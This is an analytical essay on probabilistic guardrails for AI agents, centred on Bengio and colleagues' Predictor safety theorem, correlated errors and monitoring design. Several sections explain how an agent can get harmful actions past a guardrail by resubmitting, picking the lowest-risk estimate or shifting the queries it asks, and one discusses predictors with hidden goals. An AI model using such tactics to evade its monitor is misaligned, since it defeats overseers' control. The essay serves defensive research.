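Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They propose systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound that others can check. The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. They count Bengio's Bayesian guardrail among these systems. A learned posterior fits the last and weakest form of guarantee.

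A small invented network shows what one can prove. It takes two inputs, b, which is 1 during a backup and 0 otherwise, and u, the fraction of the disk in use. It computes

score = 3b + 2 × max(0, u − 0.8) − 2

and turns the score into a probability of data loss, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A verifier can work through the formula with ranges instead of single numbers. Since u is between 0 and 1, the middle term is between 0 and 0.4. During a backup the score is therefore between 1 and 1.4, and the estimated risk is between 73% and 80%. This proves that a guardrail with a 20% threshold blocks every restart during a backup, for any level of disk use, which no finite number of tests could establish.

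The same method proves that outside a backup the estimate is always between 12% and 17%, so the guardrail always allows the restart. But the proof covers only the network's output. If restarts on a full disk actually lose data, the company will lose its data even though the proof is correct.

Proofs like this get harder as networks grow. In a large network, the ranges usually widen from layer to layer until they are useless, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the number of units. The Predictor also takes sentences as input, so a designer would first have to define the set of all sentences that describe a restart during a backup.

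The ordinary code around the Predictor is much easier to verify. A designer could prove that no action runs without a check, that an error in the check leads to a refusal, and that the agent can't change the threshold through any of the program's own functions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system. It also describes extracting what a network has learned into code that people can verify, but this has limits. In its example, a physicist can write down a method for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognize her mother. Code could probably capture a rule about backups, but it is less likely to capture the judgment of whether an email will mislead its reader.

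Proofs about harm itself depend on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires this model to include every future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overestimate those effects. Such models "remain challenging to construct", according to the Singapore document. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or execution and persist through later updates. For example, a model could predict restarts perfectly and still fail because it had an outdated record of whether the backup was running.

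*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, and proposes that agents build a simplified symbolic model as they learn and check their plans against it. It cites work that measures how far such a simplification departs from the learned model's environment. If the error in each estimate of harm were at most γ, a guardrail could lower its threshold by γ, as with the harm bound. But someone has to establish γ for the actions that matter, and measurements from ordinary use include few accidents or none.

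Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of engineering reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers had to consider only a limited set of loads, and they could test the physical laws on small structures. A company's backup system is similar enough that engineers could write a cautious model of it, such as one that assumes a restart will lose data unless the backup has stopped, the disk is less than 80% full and a recent copy exists. A proof based on that model could replace the learned estimate for restarts, provided the sensors are right. Nobody has a comparable model for an action such as sending a persuasive message to thousands of people, so the guardrail would still rely on the learned posterior there.

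## Judge whether errors will coincide across many queries

Wherever a guardrail still relies on the learned posterior, it needs a new estimate for every action, which may mean thousands of estimates in one task. A designer cannot tell from the miss rate alone whether the misses will be spread out or clustered. Suppose a guardrail wrongly allows 1% of harmful actions, and an agent proposes 100 of them. The errors may be independent, or there may be a 1% chance that a single shared cause, such as a missing theory, makes the guardrail allow all 100.

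| Out of 100 harmful actions | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number allowed | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one passes | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 pass | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Independent errors are worse than errors with a shared cause if a single action does all the damage, as when an agent deletes the only backup. But errors with a shared cause are far worse if the harm takes many approvals, as when an agent gradually gains control of a company's systems. The main safety theorem for the 2026 Predictor concerns harms that take many approvals.

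### The safety theorem

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a Predictor that causes harm even behind its own guardrail. The designer names a harmful event H, and the exact posterior gives the probability of H both when the guarded Predictor is used and when the system refuses every query. The Predictor is dangerous if using it raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with refusing every query. For example, if A_safe is 1 and H has a 0.1% chance when the system refuses every query, a Predictor is dangerous if using it raises that chance above about 0.27%.

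It would prove little to show that dangerous Predictors are rare among all possible networks. Networks that predict anything well are also extremely rare among untrained ones, and training finds them anyway. Bengio's team therefore sorts Predictors into loss bands, each containing Predictors with nearly the same training loss, and compares dangerous Predictors only with others in their band. Two quantities enter the theorem:

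- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, under the random distribution from which training starts.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction, in any band and at any step.

At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In each band, the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous at the start is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad. Averaging over the bands therefore shows that the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell, whatever loss training has reached. For example, if one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training makes them at most 1,000 times more common, that chance is at most one in a million.

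### Why the two factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because a difficult harm requires a particular pattern of errors. The Predictor must understate the risk on every query that would otherwise stop the plan, and still answer other queries well enough to stay in its band. An appendix to the paper puts this geometrically. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each query. If all directions are equally likely and m of the dimensions matter for H, then on average a fraction s = m/d of the squared error falls on them. The chance that a larger fraction v falls on them is at most

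exp( −(d/2) × [ v ln(v/s) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − s)) ] )

Suppose there are a million dimensions, 10,000 of which matter, and a Predictor is dangerous if 2% of its squared error falls on those 10,000 instead of the usual 1%. The bound is then about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C_bad. Training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it could favor dangerous Predictors within a band only if danger happened to be linked to something training does respond to. Formally, swapping futures that the prior treats as equivalent must not affect training.

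A toy example in the paper shows what this excludes. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast of an upward move sets the actual chance of one, between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could therefore steer the number while making only accurate forecasts. Exchanging up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at +3. It can drive the number to zero, because that behavior is symmetric, but not to +5, which would require an upward push at both places.

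Real harms seldom have such a mirror image. "The backup survives" and "the backup is lost" differ in many other ways, so no simple swap leaves everything else unchanged. Bengio's team says the protection grows with the number of usable symmetries and calls this a "critical caveat", but does not analyze it.

Some people also doubt that training for accuracy is neutral. One argument in the LessWrong discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is that the model that best predicts the data is likely to pursue goals, because goal-pursuing systems are more general than collections of heuristics. If so, accuracy itself would be the accidental link, and C_bad could be large. Another participant objected that this argument assumes an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas people actually build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and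 extrapolating. Bengio's team would add that a Predictor with hidden goals must still deviate from the posterior on the guardrail's queries, and that the training loss penalizes this. However, the penalty may be small. If the deviations affect one training query in a million and each adds 5 nats of loss, they raise the average loss by 0.000005 nats. The design tries to limit this problem by requiring training to give a minimum weight to queries about harm.

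### The chatbot example

Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe psychological harm to many initially healthy users would take a long series of replies, each of which makes a user more vulnerable and each of which the Predictor wrongly classifies as safe. They assume 100 such replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

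The paper calls the 1% merely illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however the errors arise. But the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure does depend on independence. If 1% of Predictors made all 10,000 errors and the other 99% made none, each error would still occur in 1% of Predictors, but R_shell would be at least 1%.

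Even a very unlikely shared cause dominates the result. Suppose there is a 0.0001 probability that a Predictor has a flaw that produces every error, and that the errors are otherwise independent.

| Errors the harm requires | Independent errors | With a shared cause of probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0001 |

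Requiring more than three errors adds almost no safety. The theorem also multiplies this floor by C_bad, so the bound is 1% if training makes the flaw 100 times more common and 100% if training makes it 10,000 times more common.

Shared causes are common in neural networks, because the same weights produce every answer. If a Predictor had wrongly learned that a warm, supportive reply can't hurt anyone, that one mistake would cause all 10,000 errors. In the study of clinical diagnosis by Sharma and colleagues, all 12 errors on mouth conditions mistook a cancer for a harmless cyst. Shared causes also weaken the geometric argument. If a network's errors vary in only 100 independent ways, one of which matters for H, the chance that at least 2% of the squared error falls on that one is about 16%, compared with the earlier 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. According to the appendix, the protection can collapse if the harmful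 errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

Training could also make a shared flaw more common even if the network has no hidden goal. Most actions are harmless, so the correct probability of harm is usually low. A network that has not yet learned to recognize the exceptions can reduce its loss by giving a low probability for every action.

One supporting argument in the appendix seems to fail for the guardrail as defined. Bengio's team suggests that starting a network with outputs near 50% makes dangerously low estimates of harm rarer. That would be true if the guardrail compared the estimate with a fixed threshold, but it compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action. If a network outputs 50% in both cases, the difference is zero, so a guardrail using it to supervise another agent would allow every action. The dangerous fraction could therefore be close to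 1 in the bands that contain such untrained networks, and R_shell is the largest fraction in any band. A second version of the bound in the appendix avoids this problem by weighting each band by the chance that training is in it.

### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their result harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or compute. The chatbot guardrail with the wrong idea about supportive replies doesn't fit this exclusion neatly, because its mistakes are honest but coincide across queries. If the network deviates from the exact posterior, the formal definition counts it as dangerous, so R_shell and C_bad must cover it. But the informal arguments that R_shell and C_bad are small mostly address errors that would need to be aimed at a harmful goal. If the data are too thin and the exact posterior contains the same mistake, the definition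 doesn't count the Predictor as dangerous, because it measures harm under that posterior.

The theorem also depends on the exact posterior being adequate over a whole deployment. A guardrail that used the exact posterior would allow each release that raises the log-odds of harm by less than its threshold, and many such releases could add up to an unacceptable total. Bengio's team treats the posterior's adequacy as a separate assumption that someone must check for each harmful event and each way of using the system. They leave open whether the result holds when several Predictors interact.

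Nobody can compute either constant in practice. R_shell depends on the untrained networks that have a low loss, which are too rare to sample directly. The paper proposes trying to refute the claim by training several Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would show that R_shell or C_bad is larger than hoped. A search that found none would show much less, because a tester who found no dangerous network among 30 independently trained ones could rule out only a rate above about 10%, assuming the tester would recognize a dangerous network.

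LawZero says in its announcement of the result that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. In the same announcement, Iulian Serban, its senior director of research and development, calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorem gives little support for that use, because it concerns goals that might arise inside the Predictor, while a supervised agent has goals of its own.

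### When the agent chooses the queries

An agent that makes enough attempts can reliably get a harmful action past a guardrail whose errors are independent. If the guardrail allows 1% of harmful actions at random, an agent that proposes 10 of them has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through. The chance rises to 63% with 100 proposals and to over 99% with 500. An agent can do this without intending any harm if it has learned to finish tasks and tries another way whenever the guardrail refuses.

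Choosing the option with the lowest estimated risk also introduces bias, even when the estimator is accurate on average. Suppose there are 100 equally risky ways to do a task, and the guardrail's estimates of the log-odds of harm are right on average but vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 1.25 too low, so if an agent picks that option, the guardrail will typically understate its odds of harm by a factor of about 3.5.

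The accuracy argument for the Predictor covers only average behavior over the queries that arise in use, and the agent influences which queries arise. If 0.01% of test queries have a large error, and an agent makes those queries 1,000 times more common, 10% of the estimates in use will have a large error, even though the network has not changed. The error rate measured on one agent's actions may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate for another agent, or for the same agent after more training.

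*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related weakness in a common way of restraining agents, which is to reward them for results but penalize them for straying from a trusted policy, measured by KL divergence. The paper proves that this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if the trusted policy is only a Bayesian model's prediction of what a trustworthy person would do. A model that has never seen the person in some situation must treat many behaviors there as possible, so an agent that reaches new situations can do a lot with little penalty. Current systems are too weak to show the exact failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result is relevant in practice. Like the plausible set, the paper's alternative, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", restricts the agent when there is real doubt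 about what the trusted person would do.

An adversary can also drastically change an amortized estimator's posterior by making small, targeted changes to the data. More careful Bayesian inference doesn't remove the problem. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of their weights and which earlier work had described as inherently robust. Relatively unsophisticated attacks defeated them, even when the networks were trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow and accurate sampling method. The attacks also worked against systems that used the network's uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs, so a guardrail can't rely on its uncertainty rising when an agent tries to fool it.

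Two papers offer partial remedies. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) leave the trained network unchanged and adjust its input, a summary of the data, so that the summary describes data close to what was observed. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first amortized method with a proof of robustness to outliers. Earlier methods either had no such proof or had to start again for each dataset. The new method gives less weight to extreme observations, so a few of them can't move the posterior far. In a test where 10% of the data were outliers on one side, a standard network-based posterior was severely biased, while theirs stayed centered on the correct values.

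That proof covers corrupted data, which would help if an agent could tamper with a few log entries, but it does not cover an agent's choice of actions. Discounting extreme observations could also hurt a guardrail, because real accidents are extreme too. If the logs contain one data loss among 10,000 ordinary entries, that entry could be discounted even though it is the most important one for the guardrail.

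### How risk adds up

Even a guardrail with perfect estimates can allow too much total risk, as Bengio and colleagues found in the exploding bandit. A lower threshold helps only if the deployment is short enough. The table assumes that the risks are independent.

| Risk per action | Over 100 actions | Over 10,000 actions | Over 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
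| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A threshold on the increase in log-odds can also be misleading because small increases add up. Suppose a harm starts with a probability of one in a million, and the guardrail allows any release that adds less than 0.1 to its log-odds. If each release adds almost that much, it raises the odds by only about 10%. But after 100 releases the chance of harm is about 2%, and after 140 the harm is more likely than not.

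Risks accumulate more slowly when they come from a shared uncertainty. In the server example, one restart during a backup has a 15% chance of losing data under the exact posterior. If these risks were independent, 100 such restarts would almost certainly lose data. But most of the 15% comes from theory C, which predicts data loss on every restart during a backup, while theory A predicts none. The chance of at least one loss in 100 restarts is therefore about 25%, the combined probability of B and C. The first such restart without data loss would rule out C, and the guardrail could then lower its estimate.

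### Budgets, abstention and limits on resubmission

A designer can give the agent a risk budget for a whole task. The guardrail subtracts each action's estimated probability of harm from the budget and stops the agent when nothing is left. The probability of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the harms are independent, so the total risk stays within the budget as long as the estimates aren't too low. With a 1% budget, an agent could take 100 actions with a risk of 0.01% each. The budget must cover every copy of the agent and must not reset too often. A 1% budget that resets every day could allow a 97% chance of harm over a year.

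Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, with a fixed share for each or a running total, and leave the details to future work. If an A_safe of 1 is split equally among 1,000 releases, each may add only 0.001 to the log-odds, so the Predictor would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 1.001% risk. No learned posterior described so far comes close to that accuracy. Independent errors of 0.001 in either direction would mostly cancel over 1,000 releases, leaving a total error of about 0.03. But if one flaw made the Predictor understate every increase by 0.001, the total error would be 1, equal to A_safe.

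The second reply is abstention, which means refusing whenever the estimate is uncertain. The theorem measures harm relative to refusing everything, so it assumes that refusing is safe. Refusing to answer a chemistry question usually is safe, but stopping a half-finished server migration may lose data. Bengio's team says an agent needs a cautious default action for such cases. Each refusal also gives the agent some information about what the guardrail rejects.

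Limiting resubmissions directly restricts the search. If the guardrail suspends an agent after three refusals, the chance that a harmful action gets through is about 3%, compared with 63% for an agent that can make 100 attempts. But with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest agent that takes 100 routine actions has an 88% chance of being suspended. If the limit counts only refusals for serious harm, and false alarms of that kind occur on 0.1% of actions, that chance falls to about 0.015%. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the surrounding code has to count refusals, and it should treat rewordings of a refused action as further attempts.

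A resubmission limit doesn't prevent errors that share a cause, because the harmful actions pass on the first attempt. But a shared cause produces many errors, so reviewers can find it by checking a random sample of the actions that the guardrail allowed. If they check 5% of those actions and a flaw lets through 100 harmful ones, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes at least one. In the chatbot example, checking one reply in 1,000 would almost certainly catch some of the 10,000 harmful ones in the sample. The reviewer still has to recognize the harm, which may be difficult when each reply looks supportive on its own. Because the review happens after the action, it also can't prevent damage that takes only one action.
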